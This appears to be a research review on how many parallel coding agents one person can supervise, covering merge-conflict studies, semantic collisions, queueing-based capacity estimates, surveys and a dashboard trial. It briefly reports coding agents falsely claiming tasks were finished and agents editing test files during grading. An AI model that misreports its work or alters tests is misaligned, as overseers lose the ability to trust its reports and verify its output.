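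Li and colleagues read the records of 1,062 runs in which a main agent could start subagents, and labeled 804 instances of failed coordination. In 213 of these, agents wrote to the same or related files without coordinating, and in another 54 they contaminated a shared environment, which together make up a third of the total. Most of the rest were failures of planning or supervision, such as a main agent starting so many subagents that it ran out of time. The subagents often worked in one shared directory, where they could overwrite each other's files, so the proportions would probably differ for agents with separate worktrees. The proportions are also shares of failures, so they don't measure how often two agents working side by side will interfere.

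### Conflicts with the main branch

The largest count of textual conflicts comes from Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *AGENTICFLICT*. They started with 932,791 GitHub pull requests by five coding agents and kept the 142,652 that were still open or had closed without being merged. They could still retrieve the necessary commits for 107,026 of these. When they used Git to merge each one into its target branch, 29,609 merges (27.67%) conflicted.

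Larger changes conflicted more often, up to a point. Ogenrwot and Businge measured a request's size as lines added plus lines deleted, and divided the requests into ten groups by size. About 9.9% of requests conflicted in the group with a median of 2 lines, and nearly 30% in the group with a median of 25. The rate leveled off at 32–33% for medians between 46 and 185 lines, and was slightly lower for the largest changes. Most of the increase comes before 25 lines, so keeping tasks small helps mainly when the changes are very small.

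The median request with a conflict had 2 affected files. The average was 4.36 files and 540 lines, because a few conflicts were very large.

Conflict rates also differed between agents, from 15.24% for GitHub Copilot to 31.85% for OpenAI Codex. Codex produced 69% of the requests in the sample, so the overall rate mostly reflects how people used Codex. Excluding Codex, the rate would be about 18%. The comparison doesn't adjust for the size of the changes or for the projects that used each agent, so it is not evidence that Codex itself causes more conflicts.

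The 27.67% figure is a poor estimate of how often one agent's work conflicts with another's because the sample leaves out merged pull requests, which were the great majority. Once somebody has resolved a conflict and merged the request, Git no longer holds the conflicted state, so Ogenrwot and Businge could not recover it reliably. Unmerged requests may conflict more than merged ones, because a conflict is a reason to give up on a request and because an abandoned request falls further behind the project. If no request outside the sample had ever conflicted, the rate across all 932,791 requests would be about 3%. Some surely did, so the true rate is higher, but the data don't show by how much.

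The other problem is that each request was tested against the base branch, not against another agent's unfinished work. The base branch contains whatever the project has accepted from people and agents, so a request can conflict with it even if only one agent is running. For someone supervising six agents, this figure mixes conflicts among the six with conflicts between them and everyone else.

Human developers' changes also conflict often. Brindescu, Ahmed and colleagues (2019), in *An empirical investigation into merge conflicts and their effect on software quality*, replayed 36,122 merges from 143 open-source Java projects and found conflicts in 6,979 (19.32%). They excluded projects without any conflicts, which raises their figure somewhat. Brun and colleagues found textual conflicts in 16% of merges across nine projects.

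The human studies replayed merges that developers had completed, whereas Ogenrwot and Businge tested requests that nobody had merged, so the lower human rates don't show that agents cause more conflicts than people do. A fair comparison would use human and agent requests from the same projects, which Ogenrwot and Businge list as future work.

Data on human developers give some idea of how much work it takes to resolve a conflict. Developers had to think about the program's logic to resolve about 75% of the conflicts that Brindescu and colleagues studied. Someone supervising agents has to do this for code that they did not write and may not have read, so resolving a conflict could easily take them longer than answering an ordinary question from an agent.

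### Conflicts between two agents' changes

Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, tested agents' changes against each other, using 33,596 agent pull requests in 2,807 projects from December 2024 to July 2025. They found that 79.4% of the requests were open at the same time as another agent request in the same project. While two requests are both open, neither is yet part of the code from which the other could start. The two agents may not have been working at the same time, though, since a finished request may wait days for review.

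Xu and colleagues could not simply test every pair, because ten very active projects accounted for 91.4% of the 580,913 pairs. They instead took one pair per project. In 625 of the pairs, both requests came from the same agent, meaning the same product (two requests from Codex, for example), and in 122 they came from different agents. Of the 747 pairs, 716 could still be merged, with these results:

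| Pair | Conflicts | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same agent | 119 of 601 | 19.8% | 16.8–23.2% |
| Different agents | 48 of 115 | 41.7% | 33.1–50.9% |

Most of the conflicted files (84.4%) contained source code. Only 3.9% were lists of a project's external dependencies, which tools often rewrite automatically. In 57.6% of the conflicts that Git reported, both requests had changed the same part of a file. In another 26.8%, one request had deleted a file that the other had edited, and in 15.1% both had created different files with the same name. Agents unaware of each other's work can evidently make conflicting changes to how the code is organized as well as to particular lines.

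In the table, pairs from different agents conflict about twice as often as pairs from the same agent, but the mixed pairs came from only 122 projects, which may have had more conflicts for other reasons. The same three researchers checked this in a later paper, *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (Subramanian, Xu and Karthik, 2026). They found 60 projects that had a usable pair of each kind. In these projects, 17 of the same-agent pairs conflicted (28.3%), compared with 26 of the mixed pairs (43.3%).

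Comparing within projects narrowed the gap from 22 percentage points to 15, mostly because same-agent pairs conflicted more often in these projects than elsewhere. Only projects where the two pairs had different outcomes provide evidence about mixing. In 15 of these, only the mixed pair conflicted, and in 6, only the same-agent pair did. If mixing made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time (p = 0.078).

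Subramanian and colleagues also calculated how often mixed pairs would conflict if each agent kept the conflict rate it had when paired with itself. They got 37.4%, close to the observed 41.7%, and therefore do not claim that mixing agents increases conflicts. In a separate group of merged requests that had edited the same source files, mixed pairs again conflicted more often (31.8%, against 20.9% for same-agent pairs), but that comparison did not match pairs by project. Sixty projects are too few to rule out an increase from mixing agents.

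The later paper also found that in 79 of the 167 conflicts (47.3%), the two requests had not edited any of the same files, so those conflicts may not have been between the two agents' own changes. This can happen when the requests started from different versions of the code. Suppose agent A starts on Monday and edits the billing file. By Friday, the project has accepted somebody else's change to that file, and agent B starts from the updated code but doesn't edit that file. When Git merges the two agents' branches, it compares both with Monday's version. B's branch includes the other person's billing change, so Git reports a conflict between that change and A's edit.

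Subramanian and colleagues tried to rebuild these 79 pairs with both sets of edits starting from the same commit. They succeeded for 48, and all 48 then merged cleanly. They could not rebuild the other 31, usually because the edits did not apply to the older code.

Only 88 of the 715 pairs with complete records (12%) conflicted and had a file that both requests had edited. This sample contains far more mixed pairs than ordinary use would produce, so 12% isn't a general rate either. It is probably a better guide than 19.8% for a developer who starts all the agents from the same commit, because that developer wouldn't have the old branches that produced many of the other conflicts.

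Editing the same file doesn't usually cause a conflict. Subramanian and colleagues replayed 5,936 pairs of eventually merged pull requests that shared source files, and 21.1% conflicted. The rate was 5.0% for pairs sharing one source file and 24.0% for pairs sharing six or more. In a larger set of 577,045 pairs, only 7.38% had edited any of the same files, and a third of those shared only files such as documentation and settings.

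Comparing files is also a poor way to find duplicated work. Among 6,945 pairs of requests with nearly identical titles, 79.6% had no edited file in common. Similar titles don't prove that two requests do the same job, but two agents can solve the same problem in different parts of the code, and Git would merge both solutions without reporting a conflict.

### Changes that merge cleanly but fail together

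Git compares text and does not run the program, so all the rates above leave out semantic conflicts. To estimate how often human teams have such conflicts, Brun and colleagues rebuilt and tested the result of each historical merge in three projects with substantial test suites. Textual conflicts stopped 16% of merges. Another 1% merged cleanly but failed to build, and 6% built but failed their tests. About one in twelve of the merges that Git completed was therefore faulty.

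Some of those faults may have existed before the merge. Brun and colleagues classified a merge by whether the combined code passed, and assumed for simplicity that developers committed code only when their own tests passed. Attributing a failure to the combination also requires testing each change alone.

*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) measures how often coding agents' changes collide, using a benchmark called STALE. In its example, a service reads prices from a database. Agent A speeds up the service with a cache, which keeps a copy of each price after the first lookup, and changes the existing update function to remove the old copy whenever a price changes. Meanwhile, agent B, starting from the original code, adds a function that updates many prices at once by writing directly to the database.

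Each change is correct by itself, so a reviewer reading either one alone would find no mistake. Without B's change, every update goes through the function that clears the cache, and without A's, there is no cache to clear. Git merges them cleanly because they edit different lines. After the merge, suppose someone looks up a price of 100, which puts a copy in the cache, and B's function then lowers the price in the database to 80 without clearing the cache. The next lookup still returns 100.

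To measure such failures, Xia and colleagues run the same tests on each patch (an agent's set of changes) alone and on the merged code. They then count

new failures = tests that fail on the merged code, excluding any that fail with A alone or B alone

Xia and colleagues merge the same patches that they tested separately, because ordinary variation between runs could look like interference if they ran the agents again. The number of new test failures depends on the tests, since one fault may cause several failures or none, so they also report whether each run had any new failure.

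They first applied this measure to real changes from Django, a framework for building websites. From 685 merged pull requests, they selected 417 pairs that edited at least one source file in common and could start from the same commit. An agent wrote a solution to each task without seeing the other. Of 834 runs on these pairs, only one produced a new failure.

They also built tasks around 12 of Django's helper functions. A script changed one of these functions by renaming it, adding a required argument or changing the type of its result. An agent using GPT-5.5, which could not see the change, wrote new code that had to call the function. In 105 of 108 runs, the two patches merged cleanly but the combined code failed. In one task, the agent wrote a function that cleans up a phone number and passes it to Django's `phone2numeric`. The script had renamed `phone2numeric`, so the merged program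 stopped with an error.

### Why the two results differ so much

GPT-5.5 produced no interference in 72 runs on the most closely connected pairs of real changes, yet it failed almost every constructed task. The model's ability does not explain this gap, because the model succeeded in 89 of 108 runs when Xia and colleagues gave it a short, accurate message about the scripted change. Without the message, it had no way of knowing about the change.

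The tasks differed in how much opportunity they gave the agents to interfere. In the constructed tasks, one patch always broke a function that the other needed. The real pairs came from changes that developers had reviewed and merged, so any incompatibility had probably already been resolved. The agents wrote new patches, but for tasks already known to have compatible solutions. Xia and colleagues also removed pairs whose original patches conflicted textually, which made up 36% of the candidates in one batch.

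Neither result therefore measures how often conflicts occur in everyday work. The chance of this kind of semantic conflict depends on how often one agent changes something that another agent's new code relies on, and on how often that code then fails. The constructed tasks show that the code almost always fails when the second agent can't see a breaking change. Nobody has measured how often parallel agents change something that another agent's new code relies on when their work is unreviewed.

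The count for real changes was much higher at first because of two grading errors. Agents sometimes edited the test files, which could keep the intended tests from running consistently. Xia and colleagues had also run only a task's own tests on its patch, but both tasks' tests on the merged code. If one patch by itself broke the other task's tests, the failure appeared only after the merge and looked like interference. Nearly all the apparent interference disappeared when they discarded the agents' test edits and ran both tasks' tests on each patch as well as on the merged code.

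This correction may exclude real conflicts. In the cache example, a test of B's new bulk update cannot pass with A's patch alone, because the function doesn't exist there, so the formula would exclude that failure. For the constructed tasks, Xia and colleagues describe counting a run when the agent's new code passed alone and failed after the merge. That rule avoids the problem. For the real changes they describe the stricter rule, so their count of one failure in 834 runs may omit some conflicts that broke a newly added feature.

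Also running the tests on the starting code solves this. The table shows four tests that could apply to the price service. For the second row, suppose that B also switched an existing nightly import to the new bulk function.

| Test | Starting code | A alone | B alone | Merged | Caused by combining? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single update changes the price shown | passes | passes | passes | passes | No failure |
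| The nightly import changes the price shown | passes | passes | passes | fails | Yes |
| A bulk update changes the price shown | fails | fails | passes | fails | Yes, but the strict rule excludes it |
| An old report still prints, which B broke by itself | passes | passes | fails | fails | No |

If a test passes on the starting code, its failure after the merge should count as a collision only if the test also passes with each patch alone. A test that fails on the starting code belongs to a new feature or a repair, and its failure after the merge should count if the test passes with the patch that supplies that feature or repair.

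Even a careful count will be too low, because tests cover only some of a program's behavior. *Detecting Semantic Conflicts with Unit Tests* generated extra tests to expose semantic conflicts but still missed a significant share of them. In the cache example, a test that updates a price without looking it up first would pass, because the cache would still be empty.

### Measuring collisions in one's own project

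A developer can measure interference directly with records that most teams throw away. Each agent should start from the same commit, or the developer should at least record each agent's starting commit. The developer then saves each agent's finished patch before anyone reviews it, repairs it or updates it to match the main branch. Xia and colleagues call for the same records, because reviewed history doesn't show the conflicts that people have already fixed.

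Git can then merge every pair of patches in a scratch copy of the repository. Subramanian and colleagues found that the median merge took 0.02 seconds and that 95% took half a second or less. They conclude that predicting which pairs will conflict textually is pointless, since every pair can be checked.

For pairs that merge cleanly, the developer needs one test suite that combines the project's existing tests with those written for each agent's task. If an agent has changed an existing test, the developer should decide which version is right and use it throughout. The developer then runs the suite on the starting code, on each patch alone and on each merged pair. With six agents, that is at most 22 runs: one on the starting code, six on single patches and 15 on pairs. Any test that newly fails is worth rerunning, since some tests fail at random.

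Merging and testing all the patches together is also useful because, as Xia and colleagues point out, some failures may appear only when three or more changes are combined. If the test suite is slow, the developer can test the full merge first and test pairs only when something fails. This saves a lot of time but gives a less complete count, because a textual conflict can stop the full merge before any tests run.

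Collisions can be measured while the agents are still working. Brun and colleagues built Crystal, a tool for human teams that merges and tests developers' committed work in the background. By default, it checks for new commits every ten minutes. In the projects they studied, textual conflicts lasted an average of 3.2 days before someone resolved them, though the median was less than a day.

Merging and testing will not find duplicated work or clashes over resources shared at run time, so the developer has to record these separately. Comparing what the agents were trying to do finds duplicates better than comparing the files they edited. If a test fails while several agents are running but passes when the others stop, a shared database, port or temporary folder is a likely cause. Recording how many minutes each collision takes to resolve is also useful, because that time adds to the interaction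 time in the fan-out formula.

The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of agents:

pairs = *n*(*n* − 1)/2

Two agents form one pair, six form 15 and twelve form 66. *CooperBench* (2026), a benchmark in which two agents each add a feature to the same code, gets 15 tasks from a single set of six features in this way. (The reference solutions conflict in 77.3% of its tasks, but only because its designers chose features that overlap.)

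If 12% of pairs conflicted, six agents would produce an average of 1.8 conflicting pairs per round, and twelve agents would produce 7.9. At 19.8%, the averages would be 3.0 and 13.1. These averages hold even if the conflicts are related, as they often will be. In a group of six, an agent that reorganizes a central file may conflict with all five others, producing five conflicting pairs from one cause. Fifteen pairs from one afternoon therefore provide less evidence about the conflict rate than fifteen pairs from separate days.

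The number of conflicting pairs can also differ from the number of times the developer has to stop and fix something. Combining six branches one after another takes only five merges, and a single merge may involve conflicts with several earlier patches. A useful record therefore includes the number of conflicting pairs, the number of merges that needed a person, and how long each of those merges took.

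## Recalculating how many agents one person can supervise

In the baseline example, each of six agents needed 10 minutes of attention in every 60-minute cycle, which took up all of one person's time. The calculations below add a common cause to that example, and then conflicts. The inputs are illustrative round numbers, which a developer would replace with figures from their own records.

### Adding a common cause

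Suppose that a shared fault stops all six agents together 5% of the time, or 24 minutes in an eight-hour day. To keep each agent's total need for help at one sixth, the agents must stop less often for reasons of their own. When the shared fault is absent, each agent needs help with probability

(1/6 − 0.05) / 0.95 = 12.3%

and does so independently of the others. The binomial distribution then covers the remaining 95% of the time.

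| Agents needing help at once | Independent agents | With the common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.5% | 43.3% |
| 1 | 40.2% | 36.4% |
| 2 | 20.1% | 12.7% |
| 3 | 5.4% | 2.4% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| 6 | 0.002% | 5.0% |

The correlation between any two agents' needs for help is now about 0.26. Three or more agents need help at the same time 7.6% of the time, up from 6.2%, which few developers would notice. But the chance that all six need help at once is now 1 in 20, up from about 1 in 47,000.

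The average load is still 60 minutes of attention per hour, so fan-out is still six. The developer has more quiet time than before, because 43% of the time no agent needs help. But if each agent needs its own 10-minute repair when the fault strikes, the last one waits 50 minutes before its repair begins, and the six agents together spend 210 minutes stopped (10 + 20 + … + 60). Six stops at well-separated times would have totaled 60 minutes.

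Limiting how long agents wait for repairs can require running fewer of them, even though averages alone give no reason to. If all *n* agents stop at once and the developer repairs them one at a time, taking 10 minutes each, the last agent resumes work after 10*n* minutes. A developer who wants every agent running again within 40 minutes can therefore have at most four.

### Adding conflicts

Now leave the common cause aside and suppose that, in each hour, one pair of agents in five produces a conflict that takes the developer 10 minutes to repair. (Xu and colleagues found a similar rate, 19.8%, but for pairs of pull requests, not for pairs of agents per hour.) The number of pairs is *n*(*n* − 1)/2, so the load in minutes per hour is

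10*n* + 0.2 × 10 × *n*(*n* − 1)/2 = 10*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)

| Agents | Pairs | Minutes helping agents | Minutes repairing conflicts | Total per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 20 | 2 | 22 |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 6 | 36 |
| 4 | 6 | 40 | 12 | 52 |
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| 6 | 15 | 60 | 30 | 90 |

The number of agents one person can supervise falls from six to four. A fifth agent would add 18 minutes of work per hour, including 8 for conflicts with the four already running, but the supervisor has only 8 minutes left.

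The next table shows the capacity for other conflict rates and repair times, with each agent still needing 10 minutes of attention per hour.

| Pairs that conflict each hour | 5-minute repairs | 10-minute repairs | 20-minute repairs | 40-minute repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 10% | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 20% | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 40% | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The table doesn't include six agents because six already fill the hour without conflicts, so even rare conflicts push the load over the limit. The result depends only on the conflict rate multiplied by the repair time, so halving either has the same effect. Five agents fit only if the average pair needs a minute or less of repair per hour, while three fit at anything up to ten minutes. A developer therefore needs a precise conflict rate to decide whether to run five agents, but not to run three.

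Counting a separate repair for every conflicting pair may overstate the load, since one merge can conflict with several earlier patches. If each merge instead needs at most one 10-minute repair, and pairs conflict independently, six agents cause about 23 minutes of repairs per hour rather than 30. Five agents still need a total of 66 minutes of supervision per hour, so one person can still supervise only four.

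The calculation also assumes that the agents keep working while the developer repairs a conflict. If they have to stop, they ask for help less often, which reduces the developer's load, but they also finish less work.

### When one repair helps every agent

A common cause can also save the supervisor time. In the 5% example, each agent needs 10 minutes of help per hour, 3 of them because of the shared fault and 7 for problems of its own. If one repair restarts every agent, the developer spends those 3 minutes only once, however many agents are running:

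load = 7*n* + 3

Six agents now take 45 minutes of supervision per hour instead of 60, and eight would take 59. With the conflicts added back, the supervision time is 7*n* + 3 + *n*(*n* − 1) minutes per hour, which comes to 58 for five agents and 75 for six. The shared repair therefore raises the number of agents one person can supervise from four to five.

Correcting a shared cause saves the most time when the agents' earlier work needs no checking. After correcting a wrong instruction file, however, the developer may still have to check what each agent has already done. If the diagnosis takes 10 minutes and checking takes *m* minutes per agent, the developer spends 10 + 6*m* minutes on six agents, compared with 60 for six separate repairs. The saving disappears when checking takes more than about eight minutes per agent.

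One agent's failure is also a warning about the others. If the agents were independent, finding one of them stuck would leave the chance that any other is stuck at 17%. With the common cause it rises to 39%. The shared fault accounts for 5 of the 16.7 percentage points of time that each agent spends stuck, so there is a 30% chance that it is responsible, in which case the other agent is certainly stuck. Otherwise the other agent is stuck with the usual probability of 12.3%:

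0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 0.123 = 0.39

Checking a second agent before repairing the first is therefore worthwhile. If the second is working, the developer can rule out the shared fault, which in this example always stops all six. If the second is also stuck, the chance of a shared fault rises to 78%, and a third stuck agent raises it to 97%. Real shared faults don't always affect every agent. The Claude Code bug that discarded earlier reasoning affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so checking an active session would not have revealed it.

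A supervisor can use one agent's failure as a warning about the others when the failure is visible, the error suggests a shared cause, and the other agents still have work to do. For example, if an agent reports that a test command doesn't exist, the developer can correct the command before the other five agents reach the same step. If the agents have already finished, the developer can still use the failure to decide what to review again, but can't recover the time they spent.

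### Shared errors that nobody notices

Some common causes of failure don't make any agent stop and ask for help. Suppose the shared instructions give the wrong rule for rounding prices. All six agents follow it, write tests based on it and report success. The mistake would not appear in a log of requests for help, and the calculated load would be too low because it would omit the later work of finding and undoing the mistake.

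In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents, whose answers suggest that such errors are easy to miss. Of the respondents, 41% said agents often claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken, and 39% said they often got plausible but incorrect output. About half (51%) found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and only 38% relied on automated tests or similar checks when reviewing.

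A developer has to compare work across sessions to recognize a shared error. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 58% of respondents said that tracking changes across files, sessions or agents was very or extremely demanding. The survey didn't cover how often several agents had made the same mistake.

A reviewer who sees six copies of a mistake has six chances to find it, but only if those chances are independent. With an independent 30% chance of noticing the rounding error in each change, the reviewer would notice it at least once in six changes 88% of the time. But a reviewer who also has the rule wrong, or who finds the agents' shared explanation convincing, will probably miss the error in all six changes after missing it in the first, so the overall chance of finding it stays near 30%.

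### Why timing one agent is misleading

Crandall and colleagues wanted to estimate fan-out without running whole teams, so they measured robots one at a time while keeping the operator busy. Forty students operated simulated robots. Whenever a student finished with a robot, the software blocked access to it for 5 to 60 seconds, depending on how the student controlled the robot and on chance. In the meantime the student steered a second robot or did two-digit arithmetic. The experiment showed how quickly a robot's performance declines when nobody attends to it, and how long an operator returning from another task needs to restore it. Performance may keep declining after the operator returns, because the operator first has to work out what the robot is doing.

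A developer who times one coding agent while watching it doesn't measure the cost of switching. Answering email while the agent works would be closer to the robot method, but email is easier to keep separate from the agent's task than three other sessions in the same codebase would be. Crandall and colleagues left for later work the effect of different secondary tasks and a closer study of switching costs.

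A lone agent also has nobody to conflict with. In the conflict example above, a developer would measure different amounts of attention per agent depending on how many agents were running:

| Agents running during the measurement | Attention per agent, minutes per hour | Capacity this implies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 |
| 2 | 11 | 5 |
| 4 | 13 | 4 |

All three measurements are accurate, but only the last gives the right capacity. The total loads at two and four agents are also enough to separate the time spent on each agent from the time added by each pair. If two agents take 22 minutes per hour and four take 52, each agent must take 10 minutes and each pair must add 2, which predicts 70 minutes for five agents. Real totals vary from day to day, so each would have to be an average over several days.

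Measurements of a developer with one agent also leave out waiting time, because the developer can answer that agent at once. *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction*, a 2018 robotics paper, describes robots that detect their own problems and queue for help, which makes the operator a bottleneck. It proposes letting each robot decide whether to join the queue or continue without help.

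The standard queueing model of one repairer looking after several machines shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the 50-minute neglect time and 10-minute interaction time are averages of exponentially distributed times. With six independent agents, each request waits an average of 14 minutes for the developer. The full cycle takes 74 minutes instead of 60, and about four agents are working at any moment instead of five. With four agents, the average wait is 6.5 minutes, and about three are working. Going from four agents to six therefore adds only about one working agent, even without conflicts or shared faults.

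However, observing one agent alone can overstate how much attention it would need as one of several. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models agents that share one person's attention and can keep looking for missing information after asking for it. Some find the answer before the person replies. A developer who answers a lone agent immediately would therefore count an interaction that a busier developer might not have needed.

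### Measuring at the intended number

To avoid these problems, a developer can log requests for help over several days of ordinary work with the intended number of agents. The log should show when each agent stopped, when the developer turned to it, and when it resumed, so that waiting time can be separated from interaction time. The total should also include time spent reviewing finished changes. If the log already counts conflict repairs as interaction time, the developer shouldn't add *n*(*n* − 1) to the load, because that would count the repairs twice.

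When agent sessions overlap, the total time is easy to get wrong. METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI models, ran an experiment in which 57 open-source developers recorded how long tasks took with and without AI. Some had trouble reporting their times because they worked on something unrelated while an agent ran. METR judged the recorded times unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once.

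In a separate analysis of its own staff's sessions, METR (2026) counted each person's time rather than the time spent on each task. It divided the day into 10-minute windows and added up those in which the person typed at least one message. Each window counted once, even if the person used several sessions in it. This avoids double counting, but the windows are too coarse for estimating interaction time, because a one-line answer can count as ten minutes and a window spent only reading isn't counted.

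The total shows whether the developer has enough time, but not whether another agent is worth adding. To test that, the developer can alternate between, say, three and four agents on similar work and count how many changes per hour are merged and still pass their tests. If four agents produce no more of these changes than three, the fourth takes up at least as much time as it saves.

### The ParallelPilot trial

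Long and colleagues ran the most direct experiment on people supervising several coding agents, a trial of their dashboard, ParallelPilot. The 16 participants worked in research and engineering at Microsoft. All had run agents in parallel before, but 15 rated themselves as beginners or only somewhat experienced at it.

Each participant did one project with ParallelPilot and another without it, and Long and colleagues varied the order and which project was done with which tool. The projects, a dating application and a shopping application, each had six tickets, including two that required changes to the same file and two where one depended on the other. Without ParallelPilot, participants used GitHub Copilot with the same default model and could open as many sessions and worktrees as they liked.

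ParallelPilot added a planner, a logger and a dashboard to Copilot. The planner looked for tickets that depended on each other or touched the same files, and proposed which tickets to run in parallel. The logger kept summaries of each session, and the dashboard showed which agents were running, finished or waiting for an answer.

| Measure | How obtained | Ordinary tools | ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|---|
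| Most agents running at once | Recorded | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Tickets completed, out of six | Recorded | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Participants who completed all six | Recorded | 8 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Tickets completed per minute | Recorded | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Agents they would be comfortable supervising in future | Self-reported | 2.56 | 4.00 |
| Overlap or conflict between agents (1–7) | Self-reported | 3.06 | 2.13 |
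| Noticing when agents finished or needed help (1–7) | Self-reported | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Feeling in control (1–7) | Self-reported | 3.94 | 4.31 |

Participants ran more agents with ParallelPilot and completed tickets 63% faster. But its planner proposed three agents by default, so some of the increase from 2.31 to 3.25 agents may come from people accepting the suggestion. These figures are also peaks, so they don't show how many agents each person kept busy for most of the 20 minutes.

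The figure of four agents is an untested prediction by participants, most of whom had little experience. The drop in perceived overlap is uncertain because it narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons (q = 0.051, against a limit of 0.05). Long and colleagues did not report a count of actual conflicts.

Participants' sense of control hardly changed, nor did their ratings of how well their interventions redirected an agent. Nine of the 16 found the agents' output no easier or harder to verify with ParallelPilot, four found it easier and three harder. One participant described "a tendency to just keep going forward" instead of inspecting the work. Two others said that having to reconstruct what each agent was doing when they switched sessions by hand had helped them remember it. A dashboard can therefore shorten waiting times without making the supervisor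 more likely to catch an error that several agents share.

The trial also left out much of the work counted in the capacity calculation. Participants didn't have to review code, manage pull requests or merge the agents' changes. Long and colleagues checked that completed tickets corresponded to changes in the code, but they didn't measure how accurately participants verified the work. They acknowledge that 20-minute blocks may understate the difficulty of returning to a session after a long break. The results are good evidence that better planning and monitoring let people handle more agents during implementation, but only weak evidence of how many they could supervise through to merged code.

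Long and colleagues also found that participants who reported larger improvements in planning and dividing the work tended to complete more additional tickets. Those who reported larger improvements in monitoring felt more efficient, but these improvements were not significantly linked to the number of tickets they completed. This fits the calculation above, in which preventing conflicts saves a lot of time, but it is weak evidence because the analysis was exploratory and included only 16 people.

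### How many agents developers run

Most developers stay well below six. Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* analyzed 30 days of usage data from Claude Code. At their peak, 84% of users ran one or two sessions at once, 11.4% ran three and 4.7% ran four or more. Users who reached four still spent roughly 80% of their active time with a single agent. Across all the companies in the data, 6.1% of active time involved more than one agent. The data exclude subagents and every other coding tool, so the true figures are probably somewhat higher.

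Jellyfish Research, which belongs to a company that sells software for measuring engineering work, suggests that limited attention keeps users to about two agents. The data can't distinguish this from a shortage of separable tasks, tight budgets or lack of interest. They are also weak evidence on whether parallel agents make people more productive. The median user who reached four agents made 2.3 commits per hour, while the median user who never ran more than one made none. But the median user in the four-agent group was active for 32.5 hours that month, compared with only 0.7 hours in the single-agent group. Much of the difference in commits is probably due to the first group having adopted the tool while the second had barely tried it.

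The METR analysis covers 5,305 Claude Code sessions by seven technical staff in January 2026. Six averaged between 1.05 and 1.52 main agents while at least one was active. The seventh averaged 2.32 and had the highest estimated time savings. Across the group, days with more agents also tended to show larger savings. METR notes that this doesn't establish cause, and that the extra tasks people run in parallel may be less valuable. A language model estimated how long the work would have taken without AI, and its estimates were usually higher than people's.

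Most of the developers interviewed by Long and colleagues usually had three sessions open, which is more than these averages, but open sessions include agents waiting for an answer. In the queueing calculation, a developer with four agents in rotation has about three working at a time.

In all of these studies, developers chose how many agents to run. Developers who supervise well, or whose work is easy to divide, may run more agents and also finish more, regardless of whether the extra agents help. A study that assigned the same developers two, four and six agents on comparable work, and counted the changes they merged, would separate the effect of the extra agents from these differences.

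Review appears to be the main limit in individual accounts. The programmer Simon Willison at first doubted that parallel agents were useful, because reviewing the output of one was hard enough. He later began running several, but he still reviews and merges only one significant change at a time and gives the other agents tasks that add little to his mental load, such as research for prototypes. In the example, adding 15 minutes of review to each 10-minute interaction would lower fan-out from six to 50/25 + 1 = 3, before counting any conflicts.

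Capacity may also shrink during the day. *Your parallel Agent limit* (Osmani, 2026) recounts Willison's remark that running four agents in parallel until 11 a.m. leaves a person "wiped out for the day". If tired developers take longer to answer each agent, an interaction time measured only in the morning will underestimate the afternoon's.

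## Mixing models, tools and programming languages

Six copies of one coding agent share model defects, provider outages and harness faults. Using several models, tools or programming languages can help only with causes of failure that the alternatives don't share. A wrong instruction file misleads every agent that reads it, whichever model the agent uses.

Developers who mix agents can give several of them the same task and take the majority result, so that two correct agents outvote a mistaken one. They can also give different models different tasks, so that one defect or outage doesn't stop all the work.

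Six agents that vote in groups of three complete two tasks, whereas they could complete six by working separately. Voting also requires comparable results. Two agents rarely write identical code, so somebody has to run their programs on the same inputs and compare the outputs. Most of the research is nevertheless about voting, and it provides only a little evidence about agents with separate tasks.

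### Programs written by students

N-version programming means having several teams write the same program independently, running all the versions together and using the majority output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson gave 27 students at two universities the same specification and told them not to discuss it with each other. The program had to check 15 conditions on a set of radar points, such as whether the points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and use the results to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile.

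Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random test cases, because a common set might have removed the faults that the programs shared. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the 241 outputs from each run with those of a reference program.

Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If programs with the same failure rates had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

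About half of the faults involved more than one program, and the shared faults occurred at both universities. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of these cases. This mistake made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, and the first program failed every time the second did. Knight and Leveson attributed such faults to gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis, not to the specification.

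Voting still helped a great deal. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* gives average failure rates of about 700 per million inputs for one program and 40 per million for three programs voting. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed about once per million inputs. Knight and Leveson stressed that they had concluded only that independence did not hold for this problem. A NASA-led group later reached the same conclusion using 20 programs from four universities.

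### The same experiment with coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with the original specification. They used five harnesses (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) with 23 models, and asked each model to write the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. Most of the others produced no usable program or crashed immediately, and only four gave a wrong answer.

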